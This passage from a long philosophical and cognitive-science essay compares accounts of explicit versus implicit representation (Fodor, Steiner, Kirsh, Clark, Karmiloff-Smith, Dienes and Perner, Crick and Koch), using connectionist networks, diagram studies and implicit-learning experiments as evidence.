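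Information can also be spread over several units without having a token. In code B, from the earlier example of the face, the house and the lamp, a face produces (1, 1) when the lamp is on and (0, 0) when it is off. No unit is active in both patterns, so the face has no token of its own and is implicit in code B on the structural view.

### Which belief did the work?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a larger network of this kind, with 16 input units, a middle layer of four hidden units, and one output unit. They trained it to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the network has 68 connection strengths. It also has five biases, which are constants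 added to the units' inputs. All 16 judgements depend on the same four hidden units, and none of these units stands for a particular proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues contrast their network with an older model of memory, in which each proposition has its own node. A researcher can delete "cats have paws" from that model and leave "cats have fur" untouched. It also makes sense to ask which propositions were active during a particular inference. Ramsey and colleagues argue that common sense treats beliefs in the same way. If Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying about his evening. We assume that there is a fact about which belief led him there. If human memory resembles their network, they argue, people do not have beliefs of the kind common sense describes.

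Fodor could reply that the network does contain explicit tokens. The input pattern encodes "dogs have fur", the output encodes "true", and the connections only take the network from one to the other, like the wiring of a calculator. Fodor and Pylyshyn already accept that such transitions need not be explicit. This reply works quite well when someone asks the network whether the stored proposition is true. It is less convincing for Clouseau if the information that the hotel is closed can influence his conclusion through the connections without ever appearing as a pattern of activity. The slogan would then imply that his belief about the hotel did not cause the conclusion, even though the information influenced it.

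Fodor and Pylyshyn accept networks as hardware, so they could also treat the network as a description of the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. But this defence requires evidence that the brain's networks implement symbols, and the network that evaluates the 16 propositions shows that a system can store and use facts without implementing symbols.

### Can symbols share neurons?

Steiner keeps Fodor's requirement of a distinct vehicle but not his requirement of syntax. He defines a content as explicit in a system at a given time if the occurrence of a distinct physical structure has the function of carrying that content in the system at that time. The structure need not have its own boundaries. It can be scattered across the brain, and each of its neurons can also belong to other vehicles. But if exactly the same activity carried two contents at once, neither would be explicit.

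This definition is easier to reconcile with neuroscience, since neuroscientists do not expect to find a neuron or a fixed group of neurons reserved for each content. Under it, the cat's distributed pattern is explicit and the superposed ages are implicit. Steiner also rejects Fodor's slogan as too strong. He doubts that thoughts could cause anything without at least one explicit representation, but he accepts that information in the connections can influence what happens without being explicit.

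It is less clear how to identify a vehicle. Steiner says that researchers recognise it among the firing neurons by the content they attribute to it, so they would need to know the content before they could find the vehicle that makes it explicit. In code B, a later stage might respond whenever the two units match. A researcher could then call the match a vehicle with the function of carrying "face", which would mean that code B makes the face explicit. Steiner's definition does not settle whether a relation between units counts as a distinct structure.

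Memory raises another difficulty, because accounts differ on whether stored information is explicit while it isn't being used. In the local version of the pet network, the connection of strength 15 carries only the cat's age, so it seems distinct enough. But Steiner ties explicitness to what is occurring in the system at the time, and the connection is there whether or not anyone asks about the cat. Fodor and Pylyshyn count the symbols in a computer's memory as explicit even while nothing is reading them.

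## How much computation may it take to reach explicit information?

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), Kirsh argues that information is explicit only if a system can reach it with very little computation. If the system has to work to obtain the information, the information is to that extent implicit, whatever symbols the system contains. Kirsh's example is the cube root of 125. Someone who calculates it starts with a description that is not explicitly about 5 and ends with one that is. The calculation adds no new facts, because "the cube root of 125" already fixes the answer. Kirsh therefore describes computation as a process of making implicit information explicit.

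### Words on a page

Kirsh warned against using written language as the model for explicit information in the mind. Steiner lists the four properties that, according to Kirsh, make written words seem explicit. A word has a visible location, its meaning is definite, it keeps that meaning in other sentences, and the meaning is available without translation to anyone who knows the language. Mental representations may well lack some of these properties. A pattern of activity can be scattered across the brain and can mean different things in different contexts. Even the symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe need not be available in this way, since a person has no access to the symbols inside her visual system.

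The four properties do not always go together in language either. Kirsh's *Implicit and Explicit Representation* (2003) gives the grammatical sentence "police police police police police", which means that police whom other police police also police police. "Mice cats chase eat cheese" has the same structure and is much easier to follow. Every word in Kirsh's sentence is visible and familiar, but few readers recover the meaning, because they have to work out which words are nouns and which are verbs. The sentence can also mean that police police those police whom police police, although Kirsh calls it unambiguous. This second reading adds to the reader's work. We are inclined to call the meaning explicit, because the sentence states it, and also implicit, because hardly anyone can find it.

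Kirsh gives priority to availability, so the four conditions he proposes instead concern what a system can do with its symbols. As Steiner reports them, the first is that the system can easily separate one symbol from another. The second is that it can trivially tell which symbol it has and what the symbol means. The third is that it can read the symbol in constant time and that the symbol fits within its span of attention. The fourth is that what a symbol makes explicit depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. Kirsh still seems to require a distinct vehicle, but he no longer thinks that having one is enough.

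### Three ways to write 5

Kirsh also treats explicitness as a matter of degree. The more computation a creature needs to extract a piece of information from a representation, the less explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature. The numeral 5 encodes the number 5 very explicitly for most people. "The fifth root of 3125" encodes the same number less explicitly, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" even less explicitly.

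How much less computation C needs depends on the method. Suppose C knows the answer is a whole number and tries 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. If C multiplies by one factor at a time, raising a number to the fifth power takes four multiplications and raising it to the seventeenth takes sixteen. Repeated squaring takes fewer. For a seventeenth power, C can square the number four times and then multiply the result by the original number.

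| Method | Fifth root of 3125 | Seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 |
|---|---|---|
| Try 2 to 5, one factor at a time | 16 multiplications | 64 multiplications |
| Try 2 to 5, squaring repeatedly | 12 multiplications | 20 multiplications |
| Look at the last digit and the length | None | None |
| Recall the powers of 5 | One act of recall | One act of recall |

The last-digit method works because a whole number whose powers end in 5 must itself end in 5. Both roots are also less than 10, since 3125 has fewer than six digits and 762,939,453,125 has fewer than eighteen, so both must be 5. The two roots are about equally explicit for someone who knows this trick or has memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth, although the symbols on the paper have not changed.

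So the measure is incomplete until someone specifies C's methods. "The computation C needs" could mean the cheapest method that C knows or the one that C actually uses, which differ for a person who knows the trick but doesn't think of it. Kirsh accepts that the measure requires a substantive theory of how the parts of a cognitive system find and use information. He also notes that networks can trade connections for time. A network with more connections into the region that carries the information needs less processing afterwards. A measure that counts only steps can therefore rank two systems differently from one that also counts hardware.

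To measure how much computation it takes to reach information, we must also decide whether the system doing the computation includes only the brain or the rest of the body as well. In another experiment, Kirsh asked people to work out the total value of the coins in a picture. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when they could use their hands than when they had to keep them still. The picture and the total were the same in both cases, but people who could use their hands had less to do in their heads.

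Kirsh says that a system does not represent information even implicitly if recovering it would take so much computation that no procedure in the system could reliably use it. This limit excludes some of the theorems that follow from Euclid's axioms, whereas on Dennett's definition someone who has stored the axioms implicitly represents them all. Kirsh applies the limit to programs that work out shape from a pair of images by assuming that surfaces are smooth. Such a program succeeds only if the assumption is true, but it cannot recover the assumption if it has no vocabulary for smoothness. Kirsh calls smoothness a success condition of the program and says the program need not represent it. Marr's definition implies much the same about rigidity.

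### A pulley problem in words and in a diagram

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) uses a physics problem to show how two representations can carry the same information but require very different amounts of computation to access it. Two weights hang from an arrangement of ropes and three pulleys. The first weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing and there is no friction. The problem is to find how many times heavier the second weight is than the first if nothing moves.

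If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A pulls with a force of 1 on each side, so A pulls down on its own rope with a force of 2. That rope has the same tension along its whole length and lifts pulley C on both sides, which gives a force of 4. Pulley C and the first rope hold up the second weight with forces of 4 and 1, so it must be 5.

Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements about which objects there are and what hangs from what. They then modelled a reader who knows four rules of physics and searches the list one item at a time. The reader needs seven inferences to reach the answer and inspects items 138 times. Two of the inferences account for 56 of these inspections. Both concern a weight, and their rules apply only if no other rope holds that weight up, so the reader must check the entire list.

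Larkin and Simon next indexed the same information by location, as a diagram does. A reader who attends to one location now gets everything there at once and can move directly to a neighbouring location. A few false starts are possible, but each fails immediately, and almost all the searching disappears. Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if the same inferences can be drawn easily and quickly from both. The list and the diagram are only informationally equivalent.

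The figure of 138 describes the model reader, and other readers would do better or worse. An index to the list would remove much of the search. The figure also leaves out the work of taking in a whole location. Human vision does this well, but a computer given the drawing as a grid of pixels would first have to find the ropes. Larkin and Simon stress that the value of a diagram depends on the reader's procedures. A chess expert sees at once that a file (a column of squares running from one player's side to the other's) is open, while a beginner may see only separate empty squares. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams will find them largely useless.

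People's performance can differ greatly between representations of the same problem. *What constitutes an effective representation?* (Cheng, 2016) cites an experiment on Larkin and Simon's mechanics problem that found a six-fold benefit from a better representation. It also reports that people can take up to 16 times as long on one version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, as on a logically identical one. Such times cover the whole task, so they are only a rough guide to how much computation it takes to extract any one piece of information.

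In the experiments in *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning*, people had to combine statements such as "Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both" and "Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both". It follows that Julia is in Atlanta unless Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia, but people find this hard to work out. Diagrams that made the alternative possibilities more explicit helped, but diagrams that only used icons to mark the kind of "or" made no difference.

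### What constant time means

A procedure runs in constant time if some fixed number of steps is always enough, however large the input. Suppose the pulley problem also described a thousand ropes in another part of the workshop. The reader of the list would have to check all of them before concluding that nothing else holds up the first weight, and then check them again for the second. The reader of the diagram would still look only at the weights and the ropes attached to them. Kirsh's condition is meant to rule out searching an unsorted list, which takes longer as the list grows, but to allow looking something up at a known location, which need not take longer.

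The constant-time condition requires a fixed number of steps but does not limit how large that number may be. A procedure that always takes a billion steps meets the condition. Finding a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving the list does not, because the search needs one more step each time the list doubles in length. But searching a million names this way takes only about 20 steps, so it is far quicker in practice.

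If there are only finitely many possible inputs, any procedure that always finishes has a constant bound, which is the number of steps it takes on the hardest input. Chess has finitely many positions, so a program that finds the best move by trying every continuation runs in constant time in this sense, although no computer could ever complete the calculation. The bound is even more trivial for a single input, since a program that always prints 5 finds the fifth root of 3125 in one step. The constant-time condition excludes something only when a theorist specifies a family of problems with no limit on input size, such as finding the fifth root of any number, and a procedure that handles them all.

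This is a problem for Kirsh's requirement that a symbol should fit within the system's span of attention. If the span is fixed and the system has a finite alphabet, only finitely many symbols fit, so every reading procedure that finishes meets the constant bound. If there is no fixed span, even reading a symbol from end to end takes longer as the symbol gets longer.

### Can a sentence be explicit?

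The computer scientist Robert Hadley objected that constant time is far too strict a condition, because it rules out nearly every sentence of natural language. People take longer to read a long sentence than a short one, and they must also work out how the words fit together. Yet "the power supply is broken" seems to be a very clear case of explicit information. Hadley also argued that our ordinary use of "explicit" is less confused than Kirsh had claimed, and he proposed definitions that keep most of our firm intuitions about clear cases.

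Hadley is right about the constant-time condition. An account of explicitness that excludes plain statements does not capture what "explicit" means, and adding a limit on length saves the condition only by making it trivial. But his objection does not apply to the graded measure, which can rank "the power supply is broken" as slightly less explicit than a single familiar word and much more explicit than the sentence about the police. The graded measure can support the claim that one representation makes something more explicit than another does for a given reader, but it has no cut-off, so anyone who wants to call information simply "explicit" has to choose a threshold and defend it.

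### Easy for one purpose or for many?

Clark (1992), in *The Presence of a Symbol*, draws on Kirsh's work to argue that a code cannot be understood apart from the processes that use it. He replaces Kirsh's single scale with two dimensions: how easily a system can use the information and the variety of ways it can do so.

The pet network shows why the second dimension matters. When the input stands for the dog, the network produces the age 11 after two multiplications and an addition. Extracting the age therefore takes little computation, but the network can use it for almost nothing else. It cannot identify the pet from the number 11 or determine which of the two animals is older. A researcher could get these answers by entering each pet in turn and comparing the results, but the comparison would happen outside the network.

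People can be in a similar position. The blog post *Explicitness* (tsvibt, 2023) describes a person who can define every term in a mathematical expression without really knowing what the expression means. The person recalls each definition readily, but the expression as a whole does not combine with anything else they know.

Clark's point refutes the idea of a single scale of explicitness. Kirsh's measure is how much computation it takes to extract information, but it does not specify what the creature wants the information for, and the amount can vary greatly with the purpose. A defender of the measure could calculate a separate amount for each use, but then there might be no answer to which of two representations is more explicit overall. For example, numbers are easier to add as Arabic numerals but easier to multiply as lists of prime factors. Anyone who claims that one representation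 is more explicit than another therefore needs to specify the task as well as the creature.

Clark and the philosopher Hugh Clapin also drop the requirement of a distinct vehicle. On their view, knowledge superposed in a network's connections can be explicit if the system can easily extract it. Steiner places Kirsh between them and Fodor because Kirsh prioritizes access but apparently still requires separable symbols.

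### Whose property is access?

Steiner has three objections to definitions based on access. The most general is that ease of access depends on the abilities of whoever uses the information, whereas he thinks explicitness should be a property of the vehicle. Under such a definition, if a woman learns the powers of 5, the seventeenth root on the page becomes more explicit for her, although nothing on the page has changed.

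Kirsh could accept this, because his measure is defined relative to a particular creature and describes only a relation between a representation and its user. Steiner's own definition is also relational, since whether a structure has the function of carrying a content depends on the rest of the system. Still, Steiner's complaint rules out inferring that a brain or a network stores information in a separate place or form just because a given consumer can access it with little computation.

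Steiner also argues that access-based definitions exclude information inside specialised modules. For example, a stage of the visual system may hold a distinct pattern that marks the position of an edge and affects what a person sees, even though she can neither report the pattern nor use it in reasoning. This is a serious objection to any definition that requires many kinds of use throughout the mind. It does not apply to the graded measure as long as the consumer is specified, because the position of the edge can be highly explicit for the next stage of vision and entirely inaccessible to the person's reasoning.

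His remaining objection is that these definitions blur the difference between information that a system could access now and information that it is accessing now. He is right, because the cat's age takes little computation to obtain from the network's connections even when nobody is asking about the cat. Anyone who wants to explain what a system did at a particular moment must know whether the information was active then, and the graded measure doesn't show this. A theorist could add whether the information is active as a separate condition.

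The structural and graded views can also be combined. In *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, Martínez and Ezquerro (1998) propose three conditions that keep a structural requirement but allow explicitness to vary continuously. The pet network suggests that a structural requirement might capture differences that a measure of reading alone would miss. Both versions of the network need the same two multiplications and one addition to produce the dog's age, so reading it takes the same amount of computation. But the superposed version is harder to update when the dog has a birthday, so the difference in structure affects how much computation it takes to revise the information. Martínez and Ezquerro look for support in psychology, including the work of Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who studied how children who can already do something come to know more explicitly what they are doing.

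## What do psychologists mean by levels of explicit knowledge?

Karmiloff-Smith argued that a child's knowledge becomes explicit in several steps, and that the child can talk about it only after the last one. She called the process representational redescription, because at each step the mind recodes something it already represents into a new format. Dienes and Perner (1998) summarise her levels in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*. At level I, for implicit, the knowledge exists only inside a procedure, such as the routine a child follows to draw a house. At E1, other parts of the mind can use the recoded knowledge, but the child is still not conscious of it. At E2 the child is conscious of it, and at E3 she can put it into words. Karmiloff-Smith later merged the last two levels into E2/3, because no experiment had clearly shown children moving from one to the other.

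Psychologists who equate explicit with conscious cannot include E1, a level at which knowledge is already explicit to some degree but the child cannot report it. When knowledge is redescribed, the earlier version remains. According to *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, the child ends up with several versions of the same knowledge and can use whichever suits the task.

On this account, children succeed at a task before their knowledge of it becomes explicit. This is possible because a procedure can work without containing any statement of why it works. Dienes and Perner give the example of a program that uses the fact that all humans are mortal. The program could store this fact as a general statement and look it up when needed, or it could have a procedure that adds "mortal" to the record of every human it encounters. The procedure is faster because it needs no search. But the program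 cannot use the procedure to check whether the rule is true, or to work out what would follow if it were false.

### Why do six-year-olds fail where four-year-olds succeed?

Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder, in *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, asked children in Geneva to balance blocks across a metal rod one centimetre wide. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly, so they balanced at the middle. Others had an extra block glued to one end in plain view, and others had metal hidden inside one end. The researchers interviewed 44 children aged from four and a half to nine and a half, and saw 23 of them again about a year later. (The paper refers to 67 children, which seems to be the number of interviews.)

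Many of the four- to six-year-olds began by putting a block on the rod at any point and letting go. When it fell, they tried again, pressing down hard above the rod as if to nail the block in place. They then tried each block lengthwise, widthwise and on end, and often kept exploring after they had balanced it. Working by feel, a child with no idea about weight can balance even a block with hidden metal by shifting it until it stops tipping.

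At about six, children tend to try to balance every block at its middle. This works for evenly weighted blocks, but on unevenly weighted ones these children do worse than younger children who go by feel. At about eight or nine, children allow for weight and can balance both kinds. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children's Reasoning* (Weber, Reuter and Leuchter, 2020) describes the same order, with children considering the middle first and the distribution of weight later.

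Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder attribute the dip to how a child interprets her results. If she only wants the block to stay up, a fall is just a failure. If she has a theory that things balance in the middle, a block that stays up off-centre is evidence against it, even though she has done what the experimenter asked.

The centre theory is false, but it is arguably more explicit than the feel-based procedure, since the child applies one idea to blocks that feel quite different. A test score therefore cannot measure how explicit a child's knowledge is. We also cannot assign each child to a single level, because twenty-two of the children also built toy railway circuits, and some treated results as evidence for or against a theory in one task but only as success or failure in the other. The study was exploratory, and the researchers chose problems during the sessions to test their guesses about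 each child's theory, so another team could not repeat the sessions exactly.

### A house with wings

Karmiloff-Smith's other well-known evidence comes from a 1990 study in which she asked children to draw familiar things, such as a house or a man, and then strange versions of them. According to *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* (Picard and Vinter, 2007), younger children changed the size or shape of parts or left parts out, drawing a house with oval windows, or one with no windows or door. Children aged eight to ten also moved parts, turned them round and added parts from other things. They drew houses with wings and men with horse's legs.

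Karmiloff-Smith thought that a young child's drawing procedure runs through its steps in a fixed order. The child can change a part when she gets to it, or stop early, but she cannot interrupt the procedure to insert something new. After redescription, the parts no longer have a fixed order, and she can recombine them.

If so, a preschool child should find it very hard to draw a man with two heads, because she would have to interrupt the routine after the first head. Zhi (1997), in *Constraints on representational change*, tested the fixed-order claim in four experiments, and Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, tested it by asking for a man with a beard. Picard and Vinter (2005), in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, reviewed the research and confirmed that children change their drawings more freely as they get older. But they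 concluded that the fixed order constrains children less than Karmiloff-Smith had supposed, though experimental results conflict on how much. They also found that the wording of the instructions affects how children draw. This is a problem for Karmiloff-Smith's explanation, because a drawing with few changes may reflect only what the child thought the experimenter wanted.

Spensley (1995), in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility*, studied both drawing and block balancing and rejected most of the theory's details. She denied both that children start with pure procedures and that stable success triggers redescription. She kept the idea that flexible behaviour depends on how a child represents a task, but thought it also depends on how much the child can hold in mind at once and how far the child has grouped the steps into larger units.

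Carassa and Tirassa's more basic criticism is that the theory is about how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. The drawing results give this some support. A child who adds wings to a house under one instruction but not under another may well have the same representation of a house both times. The studies show that knowledge becomes available for more purposes with age, which is close to what Clark meant by explicitness, but they are much weaker evidence that its format changes.

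### In the system, but not to the system

In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith consider what a connectionist network would need in order to redescribe its own knowledge. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes their central contrast, that what a trained network knows is knowledge in the system, but "it is not yet knowledge to the system". Storing everything it has learned in one set of connections has some advantages for a network, but it cannot then use one piece of that knowledge apart from the rest. The pet network is a small example, since it gives each pet's age but cannot compare the two.

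Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this behaviour, but the chick does not understand the reason and cannot use it for anything else.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a mind might copy a trained network, reduce the copy to its essentials and build new, structured representations from it. The original would stay intact for everyday use. They said they did not know what mechanism could do this. They also thought that this capacity for redescription came before language and made it possible.

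Dennett suspects that the dependence runs largely the other way. A toddler who has heard "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words, near the stove and elsewhere, before she understands them. The sounds become familiar objects that she can store, recall and compare, and give her a first set of labels for her own experience. Later she can use the labels without the sounds. On this view, even knowledge that a child cannot yet report may become available to her because she is learning to talk. Dennett offers this as speculation, and accepts that children often redescribe what they know without using words for the task at hand.

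He also warns against exaggerating how strictly knowledge gained through practice is limited to what was practiced. A pianist who has trained only her hands will probably still play organ pedals better than someone with no training.

### "This is a cat"

Karmiloff-Smith's account does not specify exactly what becomes more explicit from one level to the next. Dienes and Perner try to answer this by analyzing a single piece of knowledge, which a person might express as "I know that this is a cat". In their view, a mind represents something explicitly only if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that thing, and can enter a different state when the thing is absent or in doubt. Anything that must be true for the person to have the knowledge, but has no such state of its own, remains implicit.

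| What the mind has made explicit | The state in words | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A property | "cat" | A response that suits cats |
| Its bearer, and that the bearer has it | "this is a cat" | Keeping track of which thing is the cat |
| Factuality and time | "it is a fact that this is now a cat" | Telling real from pretend, and present from past |
| The attitude | "it is known that this is a cat" | Telling knowledge from a guess |
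| The knower | "I know that this is a cat" | Reflecting on one's own knowledge |

In the most implicit case, a person playing a game calls out "cat" or "dog" as each animal appears. When she says "cat", she conveys that the animal in front of her is a cat, but she puts only the category into words. A mind could work in the same way. Its cat state would be about the particular animal that caused it, though nothing in the state would identify that animal.

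Representing factuality lets a person store a sentence without taking it to be true. Someone who thinks "this is a cat" already takes that to be true, so the thought needs no separate mark of factuality. Dienes and Perner give the example of a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone. If she acted on every sentence she stored, "this is a telephone" would lead her to treat the banana as a real telephone. To know what she is pretending, she must be able to store that sentence marked as not a fact.

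Dienes and Perner argue that each row of the table presupposes the rows above it. To judge whether it is a fact that this is a cat, a person must represent the animal, the property of being a cat and the link between them. They match the first row to Karmiloff-Smith's level I, the second to E1 and the third to E2/3. This also explains why speech comes late. To report something, a speaker has to pick out a thing and say something about it. She must also mark what she says as fact, because people cannot believe everything they hear. Verbal report therefore tests whether knowledge is explicit in the later rows of the table, and a person may be unable to report knowledge that is explicit only in the earlier ones.

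Experiments on words flashed too briefly to see fit this analysis. If "doctor" appears for about a hundredth of a second before a pattern masks it, people recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly than if the hidden word was "table". To show this effect, they need only represent "doctor". To say what word was on the screen without guessing, they would also have to represent that a word had been there.

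### What does "bachelor" leave implicit?

Dienes and Perner say that knowledge can also be implicit because of how concepts are structured. Someone who knows that a man is a bachelor knows implicitly that he is unmarried, because he could not be a bachelor otherwise. The psychologist Hampton objected that this criterion is far too broad. A bachelor must also have cells that contain DNA, but it would be odd to credit everyone who has ever used the word "bachelor" with implicit knowledge of DNA.

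*Deconstructing RTK* (Perner and Dienes, 1999) replies that a fact is implicit in a word only if it is necessary for the word to mean what it does. If bachelors could be married, "bachelor" would mean something different, whereas if living things had no DNA, all of biology would be different. For the same reason, the paper denies, unlike Dennett, that a mathematician who knows the axioms of arithmetic implicitly knows every theorem.

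Their reply deals with the DNA case, but they concede that nobody has found a general way to separate what defines a concept from what merely goes with it, so they rely on linguistic intuition. They have evidence that people can hold a compound concept without having its parts available. Roberts and MacLeod trained people to recognise a category such as "red triangle" and then showed them shapes without colour. People who had learned with full attention could still pick out triangles as possible members, but those who had learned while distracted did so poorly, even though they recognised the category just as well. The experiment shows that implicit structure affects behaviour, but it does not help decide which facts belong to that structure.

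### Learning a grammar without trying

Psychologists have tested these ideas most thoroughly with artificial grammars. An artificial grammar is a set of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and any path from start to finish spells a grammatical string. In 1967 Arthur Reber had people memorise such strings without telling them there were rules. He then told them that rules existed, but not what they were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They were right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

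Dienes, Altmann, Kwan and Goode (1995) asked whether people can control knowledge of this kind. Their participants spent seven minutes memorising strings from one grammar, then seven minutes memorising strings from a second grammar that used the same six letters. The researchers then told them that the strings had followed two sets of rules. In the test, a third of the new strings fitted only the first grammar (such as XMXRTVTM), a third fitted only the second (such as XMVRXRM) and a third fitted neither (such as XMTVVXRM). Half the participants had to accept only strings that fitted the first grammar, and the other half only strings that fitted the second.

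Participants chose strings from the right grammar about as well as they do in experiments with one grammar, and they did not tend to accept strings from the other grammar. Dienes and Perner take this as a sign that participants represented which grammar each piece of knowledge was about, as in "*that* grammar allows T after M". This would put the knowledge in the second row of their table.

But they also consider a simpler explanation, that a participant could think back to the first list and accept whatever then felt familiar, without representing either grammar as such. A finding Buchner reported in 1994 counts against this. Familiar strings should be quick to identify, but people's judgements of grammaticality were unrelated to how quickly they identified the strings.

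The 1995 experiments also used participants' confidence in each answer to examine what they knew about their own knowledge. When participants said they were literally guessing, their accuracy was still well above chance. In some conditions, especially with longer strings shown one at a time, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Participants could therefore decide which grammar to apply while believing that they were only guessing, so people can control how they use knowledge without being aware that they have it.

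This control also had limits. *Implicit synthesis* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) describes a later experiment in which people judged a string more quickly when the strings on either side, which they were meant to ignore, called for the same answer. People may be able to choose which body of knowledge to use, but not to stop it from applying to everything in view.

### Was the knowledge really unconscious?

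Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed this and several other kinds of experiment and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They proposed two criteria for any test of awareness. The information criterion is that the test must measure knowledge of the same information that produced the good performance. The sensitivity criterion is that the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, since a weak test could make conscious knowledge look unconscious.

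Asking people to state the rules fails on the first count if they never learned any rules. Suppose a participant remembers only that R and X were often next to each other in the second list. This would help her choose between strings, and she might readily report remembering it if shown the pair and asked. But if the experimenter asks for the rules of the grammar, she will truthfully say that she does not know them. Shanks and St. John think this often happens, because much of what people learn in these experiments consists of whole strings or fragments of them.

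An open-ended question about the rules is also less sensitive than the test of performance. When a participant judges a string, its letters serve as a reminder, and even faint memories can produce a respectable score over many strings. The open-ended question provides no such reminder, and she may leave out anything she is unsure of.

Confidence ratings meet both criteria better, because the participant rates the judgement she has just made with the same string still in view. But the ratings apply only to her knowledge that the string is grammatical, not to whatever memories or rules led her to that judgement. English speakers similarly know which sentences sound right but cannot state most of the rules.

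Ratings also depend on what a person is willing to call a guess. Suppose a participant labels 40 answers as guesses. She has no idea about 30 of them and gets 15 right. She has a faint hunch about the other 10, which she doesn't think is worth mentioning, and gets 8 right. Her score on "guesses" is then 23 out of 40, or about 58%, and everything above chance comes from hunches she was conscious of.

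Comparing confidence in right and wrong answers avoids this problem but has another. Suppose someone consciously follows the rule that every string beginning with X is grammatical, and the rule is right 70% of the time. She is equally sure of all her answers, so her confidence does not predict when she is right, even though her knowledge of the rule is conscious. Dienes and Perner accept that the comparison works only if people apply their knowledge probabilistically, as they believe people do with artificial grammars. Results also vary between studies. Chan found no link between confidence and accuracy in people who had only memorised strings, but a strong one in people who had looked for rules. Manza and Reber, using different strings, found a link even in people who had only memorised them.

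The best evidence that the guesses draw on something different comes from the 1995 experiments, in which some participants had to produce random numbers while they judged the strings. The extra task made their confident answers less accurate, and even worse than their guesses, but it did not harm the guesses. If guesses came from faint traces of the same conscious knowledge, we would expect the task to harm them too. People may have used the word "guess" differently when they were busy, but the result still makes it hard to attribute the above-chance guesses entirely to hunches that people had failed to mention.

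### What a failed report leaves open

Suppose a test meets both criteria and a person still cannot report something that guides her behaviour. We can then infer that the information is not available, at that moment and in the form the question requires, to the processes that produce her answer. It may still have a distinct vehicle, because a failed report is compatible with several forms of storage. The information might be superposed in connections, as Dienes and Berry suppose for artificial grammars. It might have a separate token that represents a property but not the thing that has it. Or it might be fully explicit in a part of the brain that does not provide information to the processes that produce speech.

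Sometimes one kind of response reveals information that another kind does not. Bruce Bridgeman showed people a dot inside a frame. When the frame moved, the stationary dot seemed to move the opposite way. After the display vanished, everyone misreported where the dot had been, but about half were accurate when they pointed to the place. When Bridgeman asked people to touch the dot instead, the illusion affected nobody. After an eight-second delay, it affected everyone. People must therefore have kept an accurate record of the dot's position for a few seconds, in a form that could guide a hand but did not correct what they said. These results do not show whether one group of neurons represented that position or whether it was spread over many neurons along with other information.

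The wording of a request can matter as much as whether a person responds by hand or by voice. Marcel studied a man, G.Y., whom brain damage had left blind in part of his visual field. G.Y. detected changes of light there better when invited to guess than when asked for a firm judgement, so his firm judgements underestimated what his brain could distinguish. He also made fewer false alarms when guessing, so he was not simply saying yes more often.

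A successful report is also an unreliable guide to how knowledge is stored. Someone who has memorised letter strings may notice that MT looks natural and conclude that T can probably follow M. She can now state a rule, and her statement is explicit by any definition. But she inferred the rule from her own reactions, and whatever made MT look natural may still be stored exactly as it was before.

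## Why do neuroscientists call linearly decodable information explicit?

Verbal reports reveal little about whether information is explicit in a particular brain area, because a report also depends on all the processing between that area and speech. Many neuroscientists therefore consider a much closer consumer of the information, a single neuron that receives signals from the area.

Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch came to this idea through their work on consciousness. In *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?*, Crick and Koch (1995) argued that primates are not directly aware of activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and used "explicit" for information that a small group of neurons represents. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, first published in 1992, Crick and Koch (2002) described an explicit representation as something "symbolized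 without further processing". A television screen makes explicit only its coloured dots and their locations. If the dots form a face, the face is implicit in them, and a viewer who sees it must have neurons whose firing symbolises it.

Crick and Koch (2003) made the idea easier to test in *A framework for consciousness*. They call an aspect of a scene explicit if a small set of neurons responds as a detector for it, without further complex processing. As a possible test, they suggest feeding the activity of some neurons into a single layer of artificial neurons. This layer could reliably signal whether a face was present if its input came from the right parts of inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, but not if it came from the retina.

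They thought that a person cannot be directly conscious of something without an explicit representation of it, though other conditions may also be necessary. Their evidence includes patients who lose the ability to see colour, recognise faces or perceive motion after brain damage but keep most of their other sight. These cases show that each ability depends on particular tissue. They are weaker evidence about how that tissue represents information, because the damage would have the same effect if later stages had needed several more steps to read the information.

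### Untangling

DiCarlo and Cox interpreted the single-layer test geometrically. Each unit in the layer makes one flat cut through the space of population activity and responds only to patterns on one side of it. They call the curved surfaces of two objects tangled if no such cut separates them. On their account, the visual pathway gradually untangles the surfaces until a flat cut can separate them.

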